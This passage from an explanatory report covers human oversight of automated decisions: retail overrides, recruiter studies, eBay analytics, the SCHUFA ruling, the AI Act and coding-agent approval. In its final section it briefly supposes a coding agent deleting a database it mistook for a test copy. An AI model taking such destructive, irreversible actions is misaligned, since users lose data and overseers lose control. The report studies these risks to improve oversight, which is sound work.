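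Zalando's ranking has a different weakness. It judges managers' prices by the company's own forecasts, so it could rate a discount badly because the manager knew about a trend missing from the data. Some of the discounts it rated well may have involved no private knowledge. Zalando limits how far its algorithm can move a price in one week, but managers can exceed that limit. Huelden and colleagues think this explains some of the profitable overrides. In those cases, the manager's freedom to make a larger change may have mattered more than any extra information the manager had.

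Managers can also be right for reasons the software was not designed to consider. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of five supermarkets, found that managers consistently changed the system's order advice. It suggests they may do this when their incentives differ from the system's aim of minimising costs, or when they think the system performs poorly. The researchers used the pattern of changes to improve the system, which would make some overrides unnecessary.

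## Recruiters, sellers and whether people still look at the data

An override log records that a shop manager changed the software's price, but not whether the manager looked at sales figures first. Many people worry that those who get used to automated recommendations or decisions will gradually stop looking at reports and other analytics.

That could mean several things. The yoghurt manager might stop opening the sales report, or spend less time on it. He or she might read it as carefully as before but let the software's order stand whatever the figures show. Or the manager might read the report every day and learn nothing from it, which would become apparent only when the software was down and somebody had to order without it. Researchers can measure these separately by counting clicks, timing people, comparing their decisions with the data, and testing them without the software. Any of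 these measures can mislead by itself. For example, some of the life-support students opened every reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Much of the evidence comes from hiring, where the data are CVs and researchers can log which parts of each one a recruiter opens.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website and asked each to review 44 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, and so knew how good each applicant was at maths. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

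One group worked without AI. The other three saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or practically always, and were told how accurate their AI was. Recruiters judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 more without feedback. Each section of a CV was hidden behind a button, so the website could record clicks as well as time spent. The table combines the averages for recruiters without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimates of how much each AI changed those averages. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

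| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI almost always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per CV | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per CV | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that people with a very good AI "fall asleep at the wheel", and that a firm may get better decisions by giving its staff a worse one. The data support a narrower conclusion, because the 75 and 85 percent groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer on a ten-point score that also counts recruiters' confidence (7.37 compared with 7.16), but even that is borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables).

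The result for time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about as long on each CV as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75 percent AI took ten seconds longer. This is better described as a mediocre AI slowing people down than as a good AI making them lose interest.

The AI had no significant effect on clicks. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99 percent of the time opened about eight sections of each CV and rejected 15 percent of its recommendations. Dell'Acqua had hired them for an hour, so they may have felt they should earn their fee.

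The figure for how often recruiters followed the AI that was 75 percent accurate may not be a simple measure of agreement. If they agreed with it on only 53 percent of applications and still got 75 percent right, they must have caught about 95 percent of its mistakes. That is hard to believe of people who were right 72 percent of the time without help.

Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. But recruiters with and without AI both improved a little, and the AI group's advantage didn't grow. It was 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the main task and 3.1 in the second.

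In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that the two groups' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. One group read that its AI had been performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", while the other read "well" with "some mistakes". This wording could have caused the difference in behaviour. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the result for time and effort.

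Collins also thinks that the recruiters with the 85 percent AI were too alert. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have scored 85 percent instead of 74. By the earlier formula, they changed about 18 right recommendations to wrong ones in every 100 applications and corrected about 8 wrong ones. The AI made only 15 mistakes per 100, so even correcting all of them would not have offset the errors the recruiters introduced. The recruiters were looking at the data, but when they disagreed with the AI, they would usually have done better to accept its recommendation.

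### Telling people to check

Employers could tell staff to examine applicants' data more closely. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with 93 people, mostly psychology students. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two management jobs, and participants had up to ten minutes per job to choose the best five. The front page showed the ratings and a few keywords. Further pages covered each applicant's education, experience and personality, and included the transcript of a conversation with a chatbot.

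The researchers had planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Nobody could find these errors from the front page alone.

One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make mistakes and that they should verify the ratings. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

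| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning made people look at more of the data, as measured in the first two rows, but the groups did not differ significantly on many other measures. Telling people they were responsible had no significant effect on checking, and neither instruction significantly changed how many of the right applicants people chose.

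The warning made people check more but did not clearly improve their choices. The task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since people given basic instructions already chose more than four of the right five applicants. Still, the result fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that informing people about errors improves decisions. That conclusion seems to rest on a correlation between opening more of the detailed pages and choosing better applicants (0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second). Careful people may do both, so the extra checking may not have caused the better choices.

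The warned group rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. However, two of the four questions behind this score asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted ratings unchecked, so part of the difference reflects only that the warned group reported more checking.

Kupfer and colleagues also varied the dashboard's front page. Half the participants saw one overall score for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. For the first job, people with the single score spent 106 seconds on that page, compared with 181 for the others. They opened just as many of the deeper pages and chose about as well. They seem to have spent less time on the front page only because one number is quicker to read than three.

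Another option is to make people look at the data before they see any recommendation. In a German laboratory experiment, 122 people chose sales managers in five rounds, each time from six applicants who introduced themselves in one-minute recordings. Some participants got no help, some saw a ranking before they listened, and some saw it only after making a provisional choice, which they could then change. The ranking was always right, although nobody told the participants this.

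The ranking did not make people significantly faster or more accurate, even when they saw it first. By the last two rounds, almost everyone chose one of the best applicants with or without it. But people who saw the ranking after making a provisional choice were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select staff rose more. The ranking matched their provisional choice in 84 percent of cases, so they may have enjoyed having it confirmed. A less accurate system might have confused them or led them to abandon good choices. The experiment included no wrong rankings, so it can't show whether looking at the data before the ranking helps people catch errors.

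### What sellers gain from a dashboard

These hiring experiments don't show what a business loses if its people stop looking at the data, but the reverse case, in which people get more data to look at, gives a rough idea. In 2016 eBay introduced Seller Hub, a dashboard that shows sellers their sales, page views and other measures of performance. eBay offered it to randomly chosen groups of sellers in seven stages, so Bar-Gill, Brynjolfsson and Hak (2023), in *Helping Small Businesses become more Data-Driven*, could compare sellers who had access with those still waiting. Most of the sellers sold between $10,000 and $100,000 of goods a year on eBay.

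Access raised weekly revenue by 3.6 percent on average, a figure repeated in the published version (Bar-Gill, Brynjolfsson and Hak, 2024). For a seller with $50,000 in annual sales, this would add $1,800 in sales, though not in profit. The effect grew from about 3 percent in the first three weeks to between 6 and 8 percent from the sixth week. Many sellers who were offered access did not take it up. If the whole effect came from those who did, it raised their revenue by 12.5 percent, which the researchers treat as an upper bound.

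More than a third of the effect came through sellers' active monitoring of their performance. This estimate is less certain than that of the average effect, because eBay assigned access at random but sellers chose how closely to watch the figures.

In *The Value of Descriptive Analytics*, Berman and Israeli (2022) followed more than 1,500 online retailers that signed up for an analytics service at different times. Average weekly revenue rose by 4 to 10 percent after they signed up, but only retailers that used the service's dashboard gained. A firm that counted its analytics subscriptions would therefore learn little about whether anyone was benefiting from them.

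Nobody assigned these retailers at random, and a retailer that logs in regularly may be better run in other ways. In an earlier version of the study, *The Value of Descriptive Analytics* (2020), Berman and Israeli try to address some of this, for example by using surges in traffic to the analytics company's website to find retailers that probably signed up because they had just heard of the service, rather than because business was about to improve. That helps account for when retailers signed up, but less for differences between those that log in and those that don't.

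The dashboard did not seem to work by helping retailers set prices or adjust their advertising. Many had added tools to find new customers or personalise their websites, and among these retailers, too, only those that used the dashboard gained. Berman and Israeli suggest that the dashboard helped retailers see which of their other investments were working. The eBay result is similar in that average prices did not rise among sellers with access, though these sellers sold more items, listed more new ones and received better customer feedback.

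A seller who lets software set prices may lose nothing by ignoring the price data, since the software may well use it better than the seller did. But a seller who used to open the dashboard mainly to set prices may now stop opening it at all, and miss a run of complaints or a sudden interest in one product. The seller would then do worse on decisions that nobody had automated. Neither study tested this, since both measured what people gain when they get a dashboard, not what they lose when they stop using one.

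### Taking the predictions away

Researchers can find out what people have learned from the data by removing the aid. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, did this with 291 people in an online investment game. In each of 60 rounds, players saw whether each of four experts expected the market to be high or low, then chose between a risky investment and a safe one. In a strong economy, one expert was right 80 percent of the time and another 50 percent, and in a weak economy their accuracy rates were reversed. Players did not know this pattern, but they could work it out because they saw the true state of the market after every round.

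For the first 30 rounds, about half the players also saw predictions from a machine-learning model that was right about 85 percent of the time. The predictions then stopped without warning.

| Best choice made | With predictions at first | Never had predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 rounds | 71.7% | 60.2% |
| Last 30 rounds, with no predictions for anyone | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| All 60 rounds | 66.8% | 62.7% |

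Both groups could see the experts' opinions throughout, but the group with predictions seems to have learned less from them. These players followed the model more as the game went on and became less likely to reject its predictions when they were wrong. Their score therefore rose in the first half because they trusted an accurate model, not because they understood the market better.

They did learn something. In their first five rounds without the model, they made the best choice 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the other group in its first five rounds. The other group had reached 61 percent within 20 rounds, so people learned about as much from 30 rounds with the model as from 15 or 20 without it.

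The 3.2-point loss in the second half is less certain than the paper's p-value (below 0.01) suggests, because the test appears to treat all of a player's decisions as independent. The gap also narrowed as the game went on. Even if it hadn't, the players would have needed more than 100 rounds without the model to lose what they had gained in 30 rounds with it. An employer whose system rarely goes down might reasonably accept that loss.

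The calculation could change if the system fails at a bad moment. Bauer and colleagues note that prediction models stop working when the world changes and the patterns in their training data no longer hold. People then have to make the decisions themselves until there is enough new data to retrain the model. In the game, the pattern stayed the same after the model disappeared, so what players had learned was still useful. After a real change, some of the experts' old knowledge would also be out of date, so the advantage of having practised might be smaller, unless practice also makes people better at working out a new pattern.

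By chance, 12 percent of the players with predictions saw the model make a mistake in the first round. They rejected 26 percent of its later predictions, compared with 20 percent for the other players who had it. Once they no longer had the model, they made the best choice 65 percent of the time, as often as players who had never had it. This fits the life-support experiments, in which an early failure made people more careful. But this group was only about 18 people, and the difference from the other players was only weakly significant.

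### The experiment that is still missing

The most direct test of whether automated decisions reduce attention to analytics would be a field experiment at a business. It would give some people recommendations, carry out the same choices automatically for others, and log how both groups used their data afterwards. No such experiment seems to have been published, even in 2025 or 2026. Randomised trials of AI at work have tended to compare people with and without a chatbot. In a 2026 look back at Dell'Acqua's experiment, the HBS AI Institute at Harvard relates it to AI agents that carry out whole workflows. But the recruiters' AI only made recommendations, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about agents.

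The available studies can each stand in for part of the missing one:

| Study | What differed between randomly chosen groups | What the researchers measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | Whether they had an AI, and how accurate it was | Clicks, time and decisions | The AI never acted by itself |
| Hiring dashboard | Warnings, responsibility and display | Pages opened, time and choices | Every participant had the same level of automation |
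| Investment game | Whether players had predictions at first | Decisions before and after losing them | The data were always on the screen |
| eBay's Seller Hub | Access to data | Sales | No decisions were automated |
| Life-support simulator | How much the aid did | Readings opened and decisions | Every aid waited for approval |
| Car-parts retailer | Whether merchants' overrides took effect | Profitability | Whether merchants still used their reports |

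The life-support simulator study provides the closest evidence on attention. Students with the most automated aid skipped some checks, but only on the hardest faults. The closest evidence on truly automatic decisions comes from drivers, who looked away from the road more when the car was steering. But those studies compared automation with manual driving, so they can't separate the effect of automatic action from the effect of having any help.

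A platform such as eBay could run the missing experiment fairly easily. It could give a random half of its sellers suggested prices to approve and apply the same prices automatically for the rest, who could still reverse them. It would record how often both groups opened their dashboards, how long they stayed, and whether they still reacted to information unrelated to prices. After six months it could switch the pricing off for a few weeks and see which group coped better. The main practical difficulty is that sellers who no longer have to approve prices will visit the website less for that reason alone, so a drop in visits would mean little unless their other decisions also got worse.

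### When it makes sense to look less

Ignoring some data can be reasonable, because managers who spend time on a sales report have less time for customers and suppliers. Zara's managers, for example, could have hundreds of prices to set in a week. Economists use the term *rational inattention* for ignoring information that would take more effort to absorb than it is worth.

Dell'Acqua uses a model of this kind to explain why a better AI might lead to worse decisions. A recruiter can either follow the AI or check the applicant, which takes effort but reveals for certain whether the applicant is good. If a right decision is worth 1 and the effort reduces that by *C*, checking gives the recruiter 1 − *C*. Following the AI gives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the chance that it is wrong about this applicant. The recruiter should therefore check only when *e* is greater than *C*.

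With invented numbers, and *C* at 0.10:

| | Chance that the AI is wrong | What the recruiter does | Right decisions | Value to the recruiter, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 15% | Checks every applicant | 100% | 0.90 |
| Better AI | 8% | Follows the AI | 92% | 0.92 |

The better AI leads to more hiring mistakes, but the recruiter's choice is reasonable because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost accuracy. An employer who pays the same fee either way will disagree, because the employer suffers from the mistakes and gains nothing from the saved effort. An employer who pays by the minute and has other work for the recruiter might well agree.

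The model also assumes that checking always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua presents this as a simplification and argues that the basic tension would remain without the assumption. But in the experiment, recruiters without AI were right only 72 percent of the time. When people's own judgment is that unreliable, skipping a check may do no harm and can even improve the result, as Collins argues.

A shop could use a rougher rule. If *a* is again the probability that the software is right and *h* the share of its errors that a check would catch and correct, a check is worthwhile when

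(1 − *a*) × *h* × cost of an error > cost of a check

Suppose a wrong yoghurt order costs €60, the manager would catch half of the wrong orders, and each check takes five minutes, worth €2. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, a check saves €3 on average, so the manager should keep checking, but at 98 percent it saves only 60 cents, which is less than the manager's time is worth. The cost of a check should also include any correct orders that the manager wrongly changes.

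This reasoning depends on knowing *a*, which a manager who has stopped checking can no longer observe. If *a* dropped from 98 to 90 percent because a new supplier changed its delivery days, the manager would go on ignoring the reports for a reason that was sound last year. A cheap remedy is to check a few orders at random. Checking one in 20 would cost an average of 10 cents per order and would eventually reveal the change, although this could take many months in a shop that places one order a day. A chain could find out much sooner by pooling the results from all its shops.

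A system can also be accurate on average but nearly always wrong about one group. The hiring dashboard in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment did not recognise one academic title. Software with this fault could be right about 98 percent of applicants and still underrate almost everyone who held that title. A recruiter who sensibly ignored most CVs would still need to read those applicants' CVs, and would first have to know about the fault.

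The rule fails in a different way when the person who saves the effort isn't harmed by the error. A manager who ignores the reports will eventually see empty shelves or wasted yoghurt. If a recruiter wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant suffers much of the harm, and the recruiter will probably never find out.

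## Credit scores in European law and how overseers behave

People who are wrongly refused a job or loan have no control over how carefully anyone read their application. European law gives them some protection by restricting decisions that a machine makes alone and by requiring that people can overrule certain systems. These rules are based on the assumption that human reviewers will correct the systems' mistakes.

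### A loan refused after a low score

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

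The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

By the definitions used so far, a credit score is decision support, because the lender receives it and then grants or refuses the loan. The CJEU classed it as an automated decision because of how lenders used it. The facts in the judgment don't include what any employee of the lender did, and the ruling did not depend on that.

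### How a score became a decision

The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

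A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU reads the article as a general prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

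The CJEU considered three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to be based solely on automated processing, and it had to have a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Once the score itself counted as the decision, the second condition was easily met because SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. For the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a score that was too low led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

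The CJEU therefore considered the lender's behaviour only at the third step. At the second, a judge could have asked whether someone at the bank had really considered the application, but the CJEU avoided that question by treating SCHUFA's calculation of the score as the decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website about constitutional law, points out that the score still counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders.

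The court also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ this information, and the bank could not have given it because it generally doesn't know how the score works. Two companies could then have avoided Article 22 by dividing a decision between them.

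The ruling did not ban credit scores. According to the National Law Review, the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. Its judges had already expressed serious doubts that it did, because the German provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

### What "almost all cases" can show

After this ruling, the same score can be an automated decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. How far people defer to a system now has legal consequences, even for a supplier that has no control over how its customers use the system and may not know how they do.

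The finding that low scores nearly always led to refusals is a kind of acceptance rate, however, and like the acceptance rates in earlier sections, it does not show how much the score influenced the decisions. Suppose two banks each refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The first considers only the score. The second also examines income and existing debts, and would have refused 95 of the same 100 without seeing the score. The banks have the same refusal rate, even though the score determines nearly every decision at the first and very few at the second.

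"Draws strongly" is the better test because it depends on how much the score influences the lender. A bank could measure that influence by withholding the score from a random sample of files and comparing the decisions, much as researchers did with bail recommendations in Dane County. Without such a comparison, a court has to infer influence from how often the bank's decisions agree with the score. A bank could reduce that agreement and look more independent by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random, without exercising any judgment.

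### A duty to make overriding possible

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the person who uses the system. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit assessment. These systems must be designed to allow human oversight, according to *Article 14* from the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's guide to the law.

Under the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar, and to remain aware of automation bias, "in particular" when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision. So the legislators expected over-reliance on decision support too, even though it leaves the choice with a person.

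It is less clear what this awareness requires in practice. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the requirement is difficult to enforce and puts too much of the burden on companies that supply AI systems. How an employer organises work can also cause automation bias, and a supplier may have little influence over that.

In the earlier experiments, many people followed an aid's mistakes even though they knew it could be wrong, which is another reason for doubt. A bank could explain automation bias well to its staff and give them a prominent "reject" button, and reviewers might still press it for the wrong applicants.

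Article 14 is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. For credit decisions, the article requires only that a reviewer be able to check the result.

### The two provisions in December 2026

Article 14 does not yet apply to systems used for credit assessment or hiring. The rules for these systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The preamble to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will apply the rules.

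Article 22 of the GDPR applies, and its wording has not changed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the article's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. By March 2026 a first draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had dropped this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

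One smaller change remained in the next drafts. An explanatory note from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May contains the same clarification. A bank could then argue more easily that it needs to automate its loan decisions, provided that refused applicants can still ask for a person to intervene.

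None of this is law. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Four days later, Rijo reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, which it must do before negotiations can begin. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still listed the GDPR changes as a proposal on its *Digitaler Omnibus* page.

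### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory system

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on hiring and lending with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, followed by interviews and workshops. Some participants received recommendations from a system programmed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated.

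Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not the system was biased. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. In its summary on the Commission's website, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

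These professionals agreed with the system in far too few cases to count as "almost all". A court that looked only at how often they followed it would probably conclude that people were making the decisions. In a sense they were, but their independence did not protect the applicants.

That is a little surprising, because overriding so many recommendations should disrupt a biased system even if people do it blindly. As an invented example, suppose overseers make 100 choices, each between an equally qualified man and woman, and the system recommends the man 80 times. Both groups of overseers below follow 55 of the 100 recommendations.

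| | Recommendations of a man followed | Recommendations of a woman followed | Men chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers with no preference | 44 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 53 |
| Overseers who lean towards men | 50 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 65 |

The first group removes nearly all of the imbalance just by disagreeing so often, but it would also reject a lot of good advice if the applicants were not equally qualified. The second group leaves much of the imbalance in place. If the real choices resembled these, the persistent discrimination suggests that the professionals' overrides were not neutral.

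The results with the fair system support the same conclusion. The professionals' choices showed less gender bias with it, but their own biases still affected whom they chose. Since this system was programmed to be fair, the remaining bias presumably came mostly from people overriding its recommendations in favour of applicants they were already inclined to prefer. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have thought they had a good business reason to override.

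A reviewer who sees one application at a time can hardly tell whether a system discriminates, so the equal following rates don't prove that people don't care. Choosing one candidate over another with a similar CV could be reasonable, and discrimination shows up only when someone counts the results over hundreds of choices. Article 14 lets the reviewer reverse an individual output, but this is of limited use when no individual output reveals the discrimination.

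### Following advice that fits a stereotype

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) distinguish two ways officials might misuse an algorithm's advice. Officials could defer to it automatically, or they could follow it mainly when it matches a stereotype they hold, which the researchers call *selective adherence*. For example, an official might accept a high fraud score for someone from an ethnic minority without question but look for reasons to doubt the same score for someone else.

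Researchers ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result. It also found selective adherence, meaning that people followed the advice more when it agreed with a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

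The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They did not defer more to the algorithm either, and this time the researchers found no selective adherence. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

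That may be right, but they had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants might always have behaved differently from the people in the second experiment, or they might have known which answer would look bad. The study also cannot show how long any extra alertness would last.

The finding on automatic deference should also be read with care, because these researchers use "automation bias" in a narrower sense than the one introduced earlier. They tested whether people follow an algorithm more than they would follow a human expert. By this measure, someone who accepts whatever either says without looking at the evidence shows no automation bias. The experiments are good evidence that people don't defer more to computers than to human experts, at least in this setting, but weaker evidence that officials check the advice they receive.

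Selective adherence is harder to deal with than plain deference. A fairer system would produce fairer decisions if reviewers simply copied it, but reviewers who accept only the advice that suits them can undo some of that improvement. This is roughly what seems to have happened with the fair system in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, though the civil servants' result is a reason to think it isn't inevitable.

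### What a reviewer can still do

There is little evidence so far that adding a reviewer generally makes decisions more accurate or fair. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by psychologists, warns that people both over-rely and under-rely on AI, and can add errors to outputs that were already correct or fair. Sele and Chugunova's participants made predictions slightly worse when they had the final say.

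Another reason to keep the requirement is accountability. Someone who has been refused a loan can demand reasons from a named person, and a court can ask that person what they looked at. This has some value even if the person is no more accurate than the software, but only if they had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Otherwise, they mainly serve to take the blame for the bank. An experiment by Kupfer and colleagues suggests that responsibility alone may not make that person check more.

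A better argument is that refused applicants often have information that the system lacks. OQ said that some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong. Even a careful reviewer looking at the same data might have missed that, but OQ could have explained what was wrong and perhaps produced a document to prove it.

This is a reason to distinguish routine review from review at the applicant's request. In an invented example, a lender refuses 10,000 people, 200 of them because of incorrect data. Staff who review every refusal using only the file might notice a tenth of these errors, which would help 20 applicants. Staff who respond to complaints also see the applicant's evidence, and might correct 70 percent of the errors brought to them. Review on request would then help more people if at least 29 of the 200, or about one in seven, complained. The right to an explanation matters so much because review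 on request depends on complaints, and people who don't know what went into their score can't tell whether they have anything to complain about.

Review on request depends on applicants complaining, and those least able to complain may be the ones who most need help. It also doesn't remedy discrimination that an applicant can't see. A lender could combine it with routine review of applications unlike most of those the system has learned from, such as applications from people with income from several countries or almost no credit history. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that has studied lending, concludes that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The car-parts merchants who did well with new products offer some support for this, though most of the bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked and still did worse than it.

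Human oversight sometimes works. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites drivers who stepped in when an autonomous car was heading for danger and child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. In the writers' own experiment, however, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked. The writers want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

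That seems a more useful requirement than awareness. A bank could mix fictitious applications with known errors among the real ones and count how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly override. It could also use pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or apparent origin, to see whether the overrides favour one group. Reviewers would probably find out that some applications were fictitious, which might make them more careful with every application.

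## Coding agents that ask permission and coding agents that proceed

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has run a test much like the one suggested for banks. It hired people to supervise software that writes code, planted a dangerous command among the requests they had to approve, and counted how many refused it. Coding tools are useful for studying approval because a user can usually set the same software either to ask first or to go ahead.

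### From one request to dozens of actions

A *coding agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. A programmer at a grocery chain might ask one to find out why the stock page shows yesterday's figures for yoghurt. The agent searches the code, changes three lines and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error, makes another change and tries again, until the job seems finished or it needs to ask something. The model picks each action after seeing the result of the last, so nobody can list the actions in advance.

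Programmers can undo most of a coding agent's actions because they keep earlier versions of their code. But if the agent deletes a database it mistook for a test copy, the data may be gone, and the finished code won't show what happened.

Some coding agents ask the user to approve actions before taking them. In Manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to its documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. This is decision support, at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

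In the second arrangement, the agent proceeds unless the user interrupts. Its actions are automated decisions, and the user has a weaker veto than a shop manager who has until eight o'clock to stop an order, because a command that deletes a folder can finish in under a second. Interrupting can redirect later work but often comes too late to prevent a particular action.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

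Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to study how people's supervision changes with experience. New users let every action run automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions, and the share rises to over 40 percent by about 750 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also gives the latter figure. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users with about ten sessions.

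Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It takes the increase in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". The Decoder gave the increase less weight, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The interruption rate could also have risen because more work was done in automatic mode, without anyone becoming more attentive. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but a user who has turned requests off has to interrupt it. If people always interrupted 1 percent of turns when approving actions themselves and 21 percent when not, an increase in the share of automatic work from 20 to 40 percent would raise the overall rate from 5 to 9 percent, as in the data. A gap that large seems unlikely,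 but a smaller one would still account for part of the increase. Publishing the interruption rate for each mode would help show how large that part is.

Even if experienced users do watch more actively, the data can't show whether they interrupt at the right moments, because the data don't identify which turns were going wrong. A user who interrupts 9 percent of turns might be catching most of the serious mistakes or almost none of them, so the interruption rate, like a manager's acceptance rate, is a poor measure of judgment.

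Developers probably interrupt coding agents in many cases for reasons that have little to do with danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use these agents. Asked why they intervened, 65 percent said that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54 percent said that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such corrections to the agent's work are useful, but a developer who is good at noticing clumsy design may still miss a destructive command.

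The experienced users are also an unusual group. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. They may have been quicker to interrupt from the start, and they may give the agent harder work, which Anthropic found leads to more interruptions.

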